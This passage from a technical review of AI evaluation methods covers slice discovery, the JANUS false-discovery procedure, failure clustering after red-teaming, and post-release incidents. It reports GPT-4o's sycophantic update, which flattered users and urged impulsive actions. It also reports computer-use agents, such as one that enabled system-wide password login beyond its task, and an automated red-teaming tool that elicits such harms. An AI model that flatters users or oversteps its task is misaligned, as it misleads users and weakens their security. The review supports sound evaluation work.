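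In one dataset of land bird and water bird photographs, the background usually matches the bird. The known weak spot is land birds in front of water, but the model classified about 80% of those correctly. One group of errors was land birds that the model had wrongly labelled "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the model had probably learned to use size as well as background, which the known group was too broad to show.

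CB-SLICE needs good concept labels and a concept bottleneck model, which has a layer of named concepts that ordinary chatbots lack. It also groups only the errors, so an evaluator still has to check whether the successes share the property that a group of errors has in common.

### People's descriptions of the groups

Many slice discovery tools leave a person to describe the groups they find. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who look at these groups reach correct conclusions. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience, and trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs.

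Of the 60 slices shown to participants, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, and 20 were made by drawing misclassified images at random. Each slice had 20 images of one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli. Each participant looked at 12 slices without knowing how they had been made and, for each one, wrote down a group on which the model seemed to do badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

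Johnson and colleagues then searched for up to 40 images that fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of the object in general. They found the minimum of 15 images for 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
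| Domino | 73% |

Domino was the only algorithm with a statistically significant advantage over a random sample of errors. Reading such a sample is therefore a reasonable baseline, and it led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time.

Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a participant's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as for all slices from the two algorithms (61%). The other 40% were plausible, but the groups they described didn't underperform by 20 points.

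The algorithms' tendency to select errors can explain this. Suppose a model misses a quarter of all trains, both by day and at night, and the data include 400 trains at night, of which it misses 100. An algorithm that looks for similar errors could return 20 of those 100, and a person who sees 20 missed trains in the dark will naturally conclude that the model does worse in the dark.

Participants also disagreed with each other. For 75% of the slices from the two algorithms, at least one of the three people described a different group from the others, and for 30% all three described different groups.

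The accuracy estimates are rough because each hypothesis was tested on few images. With 15 images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 13 points, so Johnson and colleagues probably misjudged some hypotheses near the threshold. Some "incorrect" hypotheses may also describe groups with a real but smaller gap. Still, the study shows why an evaluator should test a description on other matching items before acting on it.

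### Hidden groups in medical images

Hospitals usually check a diagnostic program by comparing its accuracy across recorded traits such as age and sex. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared this approach with a version of Domino that forms groups without using the correct diagnoses, so it can sort new patients' images before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. They found 15 groups in one set of images and measured the program's accuracy for the same groups in another set.

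They first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as recorded and the other as hidden. The hidden mark caused larger gaps, which a breakdown by the recorded mark missed but the groups that the algorithm found revealed.

On real chest X-rays, the program's accuracy was around 90% in most of the discovered groups but below 60% in some. None of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, revealed a group that weak. The discovered groups didn't match patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital would know that a weak group exists without knowing which patients are in it.

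For skin lesions, the groups matched visible features such as colour and size well. In one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, accuracy was only 5%, or about 37 correct answers out of 738. The program must therefore have called at least 94% of the benign lesions malignant.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the program has a special problem with one type of lesion. The grouping uses the program's own predictions, and malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so any group made up mainly of lesions the program called malignant will contain many false alarms and have low accuracy. The gap between the best and worst of 15 groups also tends to be larger than the gap between two sexes. The chest X-ray result is stronger evidence that recorded traits can miss weak groups, because the program's accuracy there was low in groups that no recorded trait explains.

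### Searches in text

There is less evidence for text. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on a toxic-comment classifier built on BERT, a small language model. The classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% in the slice that MCSD found. The worst slice found by any of the other three methods had an accuracy of 46.3%.

To describe the slice, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from all toxic comments. ChatGPT described the comments in the slice as defending marginalised groups, and the researchers agreed after reading them. The classifier may therefore miss insults in comments that also support minorities. But ten comments are a small sample, and the researchers didn't report the classifier's accuracy on all toxic comments of this kind, a check that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

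*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a person helps the algorithm. In the paper's example, GPT-5 answered that Montreal is further north than London. The error could be a coincidence, or the model may be treating colder cities as further north. An algorithm could select a similar question, such as whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar, and a person would decide whether a wrong answer fits the same pattern. After each decision, the algorithm updates its estimate of which errors fit the pattern and chooses the next case.

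The experiment used a public dataset of online comments. Human raters had recorded which comments mentioned a group, such as women or Christians, and which ones drew a reaction, such as disagreement or sadness. The researchers hid most of these labels, which defined the slices. They trained a small classifier to predict which comments belonged to a slice from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and the classifier could obtain more labels.

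The most effective strategy was to request labels for the comments the classifier was least certain about. For several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels gave competitive accuracy. The best result for the "disagree" slice was 85.8% with 250 of the 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used sparse features, a version of the activations in which most values are zero.

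Comments about identity groups were easier to find than comments that drew particular reactions. A few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy on comments about women or Christians, probably because such comments share vocabulary. For "disagree" and "sad", the simpler classifier hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People can disagree with a comment on any subject, so these slices vary more in content. The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of comments were outside a slice, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time.

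The experiment tests whether an algorithm can recover groups that people had already defined, not whether it would discover an unknown safety failure. Results on the reaction slices may be the better guide to discovering unknown failures, since a safety failure may depend on tone or intent and have no distinctive vocabulary.

### Shuffled decoys and held-out data

A search that tries many groups will find some that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure, JANUS, for deciding which patterns to report. JANUS checks a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the input is long", that the evaluator has fixed before looking at the errors. It doesn't search for groups itself.

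The evaluator first splits the items at random into a discovery set and a held-out set. JANUS then works in four steps.

For each property, the **error difference** is the error rate on discovery items with the property minus the rate on those without it. It can be positive or negative.

The algorithm makes decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels across the items, leaving the errors where they are. For example, if 30 of 80 items were long, 30 random items are now labeled long. Any difference in errors between the items labeled yes and those labeled no is then due to chance.

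**Threshold.** For each possible threshold τ, it counts the real properties R and the decoys D whose difference, ignoring the sign, is at least τ. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) × D / R

JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which expected false findings make up at most 10% of the properties that pass. Suppose six of ten properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass. The expected number of false findings is 10 × 12/200 = 0.6, or 10% of the six properties that passed, so the threshold is acceptable.

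**Held-out check.** It measures the difference for each selected property again on the held-out items. A property is confirmed if the difference has the same sign as before and is at least 10 percentage points, and if there are enough items both with and without the property.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on questions with a known source of difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in documents full of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed a chain of three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

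| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, discovery | Difference, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
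| Needed rows near the end of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve long chains, so they are mostly one finding. Some are also less certain. When the researchers split the same 160 answers in 200 different ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain property in all 200 splits, but confirmed the combination of all three difficulties in only 132.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. The model made 66 errors on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and none of the seven properties tested passed. It made 59 errors on 115 questions from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, and none of the 41 properties tested passed.

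SliceLine did find apparently weak groups in the same results, including one in LongBench v2 with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS didn't test that exact combination of properties, so the group may really be weak. But such differences can be misleading. In another analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had an error difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one had a larger difference than 95% of the decoys, and that difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the held-out set.

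### JANUS compared with a standard test

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control the false discovery rate. It starts with a p-value for each of the L properties, which here is the share of all possible shufflings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r / L, where q is the accepted false discovery rate. It selects the r properties with the smallest p-values.

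With q = 10% and the same held-out check, this procedure matched JANUS, confirming the same six properties in the controlled test and none on the two benchmarks. To compare false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was due to chance. The table shows how often each method still confirmed at least one property.

| Test | Properties | Decoys | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS |
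|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 10 | 200 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS does worst on LongBench v2 because it has few decoys relative to the number of properties. If a difference is so large that only 1% of shuffled properties reach it, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 decoys does (0.99¹⁰⁰), and JANUS would then estimate that no findings at this threshold are false. But if the 41 real properties are independent and unrelated to the errors, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them reaches it (1 − 0.99⁴¹). With 1,000 decoys, the rate of false reports on LongBench v2 fell from 8.4% to 3.7%, which is still higher than for Benjamini–Hochberg, so Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice for a fixed list of properties.

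JANUS also misses most moderate differences in tests of this size. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40%. When the increase was 15 points, JANUS confirmed the property in fewer than 10% of simulations. For JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations, the increase had to be about 36 to 37 points with the sample sizes of the controlled test and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points with that of LongBench v2. The two benchmarks may therefore contain large weaknesses that JANUS missed.

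Failing groups can be easier to find in a safety test, because failures are rarer and chance differences are smaller. In case B, half of the 2,000 prompts would include about 25 in the weak language. The failure rate in that language is 78 points higher than in the others, while decoys of the same size would typically differ by about 4 points. JANUS would easily find the weak language if the list of properties included language.

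Detecting milder weaknesses takes far more data. Suppose a model fails 20% of the prompts in one group and 4% of all others, and the group makes up 2.5% of the test. Under the paper's approximate planning formula, an 80% chance of passing the held-out check requires about 1,270 held-out prompts, including 32 from the group, in addition to the discovery set. Prompts from shared templates would raise the number further, because shuffling treats every item as independent.

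An evaluator can combine the two kinds of tool by letting a search algorithm propose groups and then checking their descriptions with JANUS or Benjamini–Hochberg. The evaluator can't check the descriptions on the same errors that the algorithm searched, so the test needs three separate sets of items. If the evaluator splits the 2,000 prompts evenly, a language with 50 prompts has only about 17 in each set.

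## Sorting and naming failures after red-teaming

Red-teaming can leave a developer with hundreds or thousands of failures, too many to fix one by one. Error clustering sorts them into groups, by what the requests were about or by what seems to have gone wrong in the answers, and names each group. It uses only the failures, while slice discovery also uses the items that the model passed.

Grouping failures by cause can connect failures on unrelated subjects, such as a medical answer and a legal one that both ignore half of the question. But a list of failures doesn't show how often the model handled similar requests well, and naming the cause of a failure takes judgement. Most of the research is also about capability errors, such as wrong answers to maths questions, rather than unsafe answers.

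### How ProbeLLM finds and groups failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects failures and clusters them. It starts with questions from five standard tests of knowledge, language, common sense, truthfulness and programming, and a language model then writes new ones. In "macro" mode, the model writes questions on topics unlike those already covered. In "micro" mode, it makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name. It can run Python code or search the web to establish the correct answer, and a judge model compares the tested model's answer with the correct one.

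The tool arranges the questions in a tree, in which each new question branches off the one it came from. To choose where to branch next, it gives each candidate question a score:

score = E/N + β × √(ln M / N)

N is the number of new questions tried so far from that branch, E is how many of them the tested model failed, and M is the number tried from the branch above. The constant β sets how much the tool favours branches it has tried less. With β = 1 and M = 100, a branch with six failures in ten tries scores 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28. A branch with no failures in two tries scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the tool explores the second branch next.

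It then turns the failures into named groups:

1. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one.
2. An embedding model converts the question and this description into one list of numbers, so that the grouping reflects the error as well as the subject.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds regions where failures are dense and leaves isolated failures ungrouped.
4. A language model names each cluster. It sees a few typical failures and a few from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

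Pairs of nearly identical questions, one answered wrongly and the other correctly, show where a cluster of failures ends. Suppose a cluster contains wrong answers about the number of days between two dates, all in leap years. If the model correctly answers a nearly identical question about an ordinary year, the cluster's description should mention leap years instead of dates in general.

### How reliable ProbeLLM's clusters are

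Five annotators checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with every judge-model verdict they reviewed. In an "intruder test", they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the clusters are coherent, but the annotators may have spotted some intruders by subject alone, so the test doesn't show that the failures in a cluster share a cause. The annotators also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

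Even a small share of wrong reference answers can matter, because they are concentrated among the failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions developed from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If 6.4% of those questions had wrong reference answers and the model was marked as failing every one of that 6.4%, they would make up 18% of its failures.

Many failures fit no cluster. HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of failures ungrouped in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure. They also varied the algorithm's settings for four models. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at the lower end of that range, many pairings depend on the settings.

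The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had five, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error. But on 100 questions from each of four tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed about 301 times and GPT-5.2 about 114 times. Both models therefore had a similar number of failures per cluster, about 19 and 23, so GPT-5.2 may have fewer clusters mostly because it failed less often.

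All of these are capability errors. ProbeLLM needs questions with a definite correct answer, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (2026) groups capability tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail them. On 1,253 difficult tasks, the pattern of failures was more useful for grouping than the text of the tasks. The method produced 25 groups.

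To test whether the groups could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times. The real results fitted the groups much better than the shuffled ones did, but the researchers used the same groups for every shuffle. Groups fitted to one set of results will usually fit shuffled results worse, even if the original pattern was noise. Forming new groups after each shuffle would have been a fairer test.

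### How ErrorMap labels failures

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses the open language model gpt-oss-120b to write a label for each failure and then to merge the labels into categories.

For each wrong answer, the model is given the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. One problem was to find all positive integers whose cubes add up to 2,001. The tested model found all three ordered solutions in its working but gave only one as its final answer, and the label was "Incomplete solution set".

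The labelling model then reads a batch of labels and proposes categories. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, reviews the final list and assigns every error to exactly one category. It can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is the result of applying this method to 83 models and 35 datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, or 7,049 in total, and obtained 17 categories. These were the most common, along with the one closest to safety:

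| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to omissions. But whether something counts as an omission depends heavily on what the reference answer includes. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what it does. The labelling model recorded an omission because the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, though many users would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

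The shares also depend on the choice of datasets. On three difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of failures. The published figures are also inconsistent. Those three tests alone had 947 such errors, which would be 13% of the 7,049 failures, not the published 9.1%. The error count and the published share may come from different samples or weightings.

ErrorAtlas is of limited use for safety. Inappropriate refusals were rare in it because its datasets test capabilities, not because models seldom over-refuse. The inappropriate refusal category also includes the opposite problem, in a subcategory called "Failure to Refuse Disallowed". A developer who reduced refusals to shrink the category could make those failures more common.

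### How reliable ErrorMap's categories are

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the results mainly with a different language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted about 91% of the individual error analyses. To test the categories, they gave it an error with the assigned category and another chosen at random, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy because a random category will often be obviously wrong. They also report that the categories covered 95.2% of the failures.

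Repeating the labelling with reworded instructions gave less reassuring results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues inspected 100 pairs of labels, each pair describing the same failure. The labels overlapped or differed only in how specific they were in 75 pairs, and named different errors in the other 25.

The categories were more stable than the labels. With a larger sample and reworded instructions, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With half the original sample and a smaller model, only 52% did. Most of the common categories reappeared, so a rare but dangerous kind of failure is the most likely to be missed.

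### Clusters of unsafe actions by computer-use agents

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) clustered safety failures by agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. They gave the agents harmless requests and looked for harmful actions. In one case, an agent asked to create an account with limited privileges also turned on password login for the whole system, which made the computer easier to attack.

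The tool AutoElicit starts with ordinary tasks from a test called OSWorld. A language model suggests a plausible harm and slightly rewords the task to make that harm more likely. The tool then runs the agent and revises the wording based on what happened, while keeping the request realistic and harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually did something harmful for up to 72.5% of the initial rewordings of operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% of those for multi-application tasks.

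Jones and colleagues then clustered hundreds of successful rewordings to find recurring weaknesses. These clusters can help developers decide what to investigate, but they partly reflect how the search was run. AutoElicit guides the language model with templates of common harms and a list of known weaknesses, such as instructions that leave out a safety requirement. If many failures involve vague instructions, one reason may be that AutoElicit prompted the model to write them.

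### The missing denominator

A cluster that contains a quarter of all failures may seem to be the model's main weakness, but testers may simply have spent a lot of time on that topic. The share of failures in a topic is

share of failures = share of tests × (failure rate in the topic / overall failure rate)

Suppose a red team sends 10,000 harmful prompts and finds 400 failures:

| Topic | Prompts | Failures | Share of failures | Failure rate |
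|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5,900 | 240 | 60% | 4.1% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 4,000 | 100 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Stalking | 100 | 60 | 15% | 60% |

The medical cluster contains a quarter of the failures, yet the model does better than average on medical prompts. Stalking is the smallest cluster but by far the model's worst weakness. Anyone who saw only the 400 failures would probably rank the three topics in the wrong order. Evaluators therefore need to keep the model's successes too and sort them by the same rule as the failures.

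Calculating a failure rate is straightforward when failures are sorted by topic but harder when they are sorted by cause. A correct answer has no error to classify, so an evaluator can't count the successes in a category such as "ignored a restriction". The evaluator can instead count all prompts that contained a restriction and calculate how often the model ignored it.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) points out that catalogues such as ErrorAtlas report how likely each category is given that an error occurred, but not how likely an error was in the first place. The paper also distinguishes the categories researchers choose from the underlying ways a model fails, which nobody can observe directly. ErrorMap's instructions set a maximum number of categories, so its total of 17 is not a count of the ways models fail.

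Comparing shares between models can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose one model makes 50 reasoning errors and 50 factual errors on a test, and its successor makes 50 and 10. The share of reasoning errors rises from 50% to 83%, although the model reasons no worse. Comparing the number of errors on the same questions avoids this problem. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash this way and found that Pro made far fewer computation errors.

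### Why red-team samples don't represent use

The share of attacks that succeed is a failure rate for the red team's prompts, not for real use. Testers choose topics they know or were assigned, and when an attack works, they try more like it. A tester who gets a harmful answer about stalking may send 20 variations, most of which also succeed. These variations then form a dense cluster with a high failure rate, even if they all exploit one odd phrase.

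Automated searches also concentrate on known failures by design. ProbeLLM favours branches that have already produced failures, and its micro mode tests more questions near those failures. HDBSCAN then finds clusters in dense areas, some of which the search created. ProbeLLM also records the questions that the model answered correctly, so an evaluator could calculate a failure rate for each cluster, but only for the questions that the search chose.

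Changing the search settings can change the clusters of failures. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), successful prompts against one model formed 14 topic clusters under a cautious setting and 24 under a more aggressive one, with a greater concentration of medical themes under the aggressive setting.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only if evaluators say what it estimates. They ask evaluators to define what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what the attacker knows and can do. A cluster's failure rate needs the same definitions. An evaluator can estimate that rate by drawing new prompts that fit the cluster's description from a stated source and applying the same decoy and held-out checks used for discovered slices.

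### One category under six orders of testing

Even with a proper denominator, a category's failure rate is useful only if different people would put the same failures in that category. Beesetty (2026) set out to measure compositional collapse, a type of maths error in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem but then drops or misuses it. The study, *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, became a test of whether such categories can be trusted.

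Twelve models answered 22 word problems, built from eight basic structures, in sets that together covered eleven languages. Excluding technical failures, 2,316 records remained, of which 1,546 were wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every answer for evidence of three types of error, considering each type separately: collapse, reasoning drift (a correct start followed by an error that spreads) and faulty formatting. A program then gave each failure one label by going through the types in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and stopping at the first with any evidence.

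Collapse came out as the most common error in all twelve models. But half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type of error, nearly always collapse and drift together. When Beesetty checked for drift first, drift became the most common error in eleven of the twelve models. The table shows the most common error in five of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Collapse checked first | Drift checked first |
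|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 175 | Collapse, 78.3% | Drift, 74.3% |
| Neural-Chat 7B | 184 | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, and it was also the model that had inspected its own answers. Beesetty can't tell whether the model's errors were easier to classify or whether it judged its own answers differently.

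Across all six orders, the share of failures classified as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Out of every 100 failures, roughly 26 had evidence of collapse but not drift, 50 had evidence of both, 15 of drift but not collapse, and 9 of neither. The order determines whether the 50 with evidence of both count as collapse or drift. ErrorMap doesn't use a fixed order, but it also assigns each error to a single category, so a similar ambiguity may be hidden in its results.

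### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to mark 179 of the answers right or wrong, and to say whether each wrong answer fitted a plain-language description of collapse. Their agreement with Claude Sonnet 5 on correctness was nearly perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. On the 142 answers they judged wrong, their agreement about collapse was barely better than chance, at 0.093.

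To test whether the category was too vague to apply consistently, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the 142 answers again. The new reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither group's kappa with Claude exceeded 0.094. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, although they had all seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

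Most of the problem lay in Claude's instructions. When Beesetty gave it the exact instructions the people had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers both labelled clearly. Agreement between Claude's own labels under the two sets of instructions was only 0.197.

The original instructions differed from the human version in four ways. They defined collapse more broadly, told the model to look for evidence of every type of error, gave no example, and told it to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

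### The missing spots

Claude originally found collapse in 66.2% of the 142 wrong answers, and the first group of people found it in 36.6%, a ratio of 1.81. Beesetty traced much of this gap to one set of two problems, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 outside that set.

The problems asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. In English, one owner's dogs each had "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations said only "13 puppies". The reference answer of 89% counts that owner's 702 puppies as spotted:

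English: 801 / 900 = 89%

Bengali and Chinese: 99 / 900 = 11%

All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The Bengali answers typically gave 11%, which is correct for the question the models received. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers as collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to four and eight. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the text didn't mention spots.

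This translation error looks exactly like a failure cluster, with a describable property, a failure rate of 100% and the same result in every model. New answers to the same translated problems would also confirm the cluster, so a held-out check can help only if its items are worded differently. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed the error because every number was intact. It found other errors, including a Chinese problem in which eight vacant flats in each building had become a fully vacant building.

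The same thing can happen in a safety test. The Bengali prompt that was meant to be about hot-wiring a car was actually about heating one. If every model fails the same items in one language, evaluators should read those items before blaming the models.

But the translation error doesn't explain the disagreement about categories. Without the two puppy problems, the kappa between Claude and the first group of people was still only 0.180.

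### Four checks before comparing categories

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure categories between models:

1. **Change the order.** If a program assigns categories by checking them in sequence, run it again in a different order. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence of each category instead.
2. **Report the overlap.** Publish the share of failures that fit more than one category.
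3. **Have people label a sample.** The sample should include the hard cases. An early sample from six languages had shown almost no difference between how often Claude and the reviewers found collapse, because the models did best in those languages.
4. **Trace any consistent disagreement to individual items.** The cause may be a faulty question.

The first two need no new answers or verdicts. The others take more work, and Beesetty's results suggest that at least two people should label each item. With only one labeler, the low agreement with Claude would have looked like proof that the category was meaningless.

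The evidence covers only one category and one inspecting model, on school-level maths problems, so other categories may be more reliable, but safety categories often require similar judgements. Jones and colleagues count an agent's harmful action only if its written reasoning shows that it acted deliberately, rather than clicking the wrong button by mistake. People verified 117 of the successful rewordings, but a developer who uses a judge model for this distinction should first check that its labels match those of at least two people.

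## Failures found after release

After a release, users choose the prompts instead of testers, and they run into failures that no tester thought of. Developers then have to notice these failures in conversations that have no reference answers to check against, and they are not allowed to read most of these conversations freely.

In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, summary measures looked good while users were having problems. The first, at OpenAI, involved behaviour that could harm people. The other two, at Anthropic, made Claude's answers and code worse, but Anthropic doesn't report any harmful answers as a result. These two are still relevant because a small group of harmful answers would be hard to notice for many of the same reasons.

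### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing overall figures such as thumbs-up ratings, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the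 wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy because it had no deployment evaluation for it. The users in the A/B test probably received many sycophantic answers, but no scoring rule counted flattery as a failure. Breaking the results down by language or topic wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the same rules would have applied to every group.

Flattery may have improved the A/B test results. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The company then judged the trained model partly by the same kind of rating. If users rate flattery highly, this training produces more of it and the test results improve.

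OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of the incident, gives these details:

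| Fault | Began | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

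The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the failure was diluted in the average score. If Claude normally solves 90% of tasks but only 70% on the wrong servers, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. That drop is too small to notice on a test with 1,000 tasks, which has a standard error of 0.95 points. When 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the drop is 3.2 points, which the same test could probably detect.

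However, this assumes that test requests take the same route as users' requests. Anthropic promised to start running evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier evaluations may have bypassed the fault. If so, the failure was also untested, and a larger test wouldn't have found it.

Anthropic says its evaluations also missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a line of code with a syntax error and then corrects it, a test that scores only the final program records a pass, even though such errors make a user's session slower and more frustrating.

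### Repeated failures for the same users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

Sticky routing concentrates errors on fewer users without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If this happens at random, about 330 users have at least one misrouted message, and probably nobody has more than four. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight users have all 50 of their messages misrouted, and nobody else is affected. Anthropic doesn't say how many misrouted messages the worst-affected users had, or whether the problem followed them into new conversations.

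The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. An outside evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

### Why the faults looked like noise

Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and the second and third faults occurred only on one, Google's TPU chips. Some users therefore complained of stray Thai characters and others of generally poor answers, while many saw no problem. The complaints had no single model, symptom or starting date in common. Users can't see which chips produced an answer, so their complaints didn't include this information, which would have helped engineers sort them.

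Because of the compiler error, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which other operations ran before or after it. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

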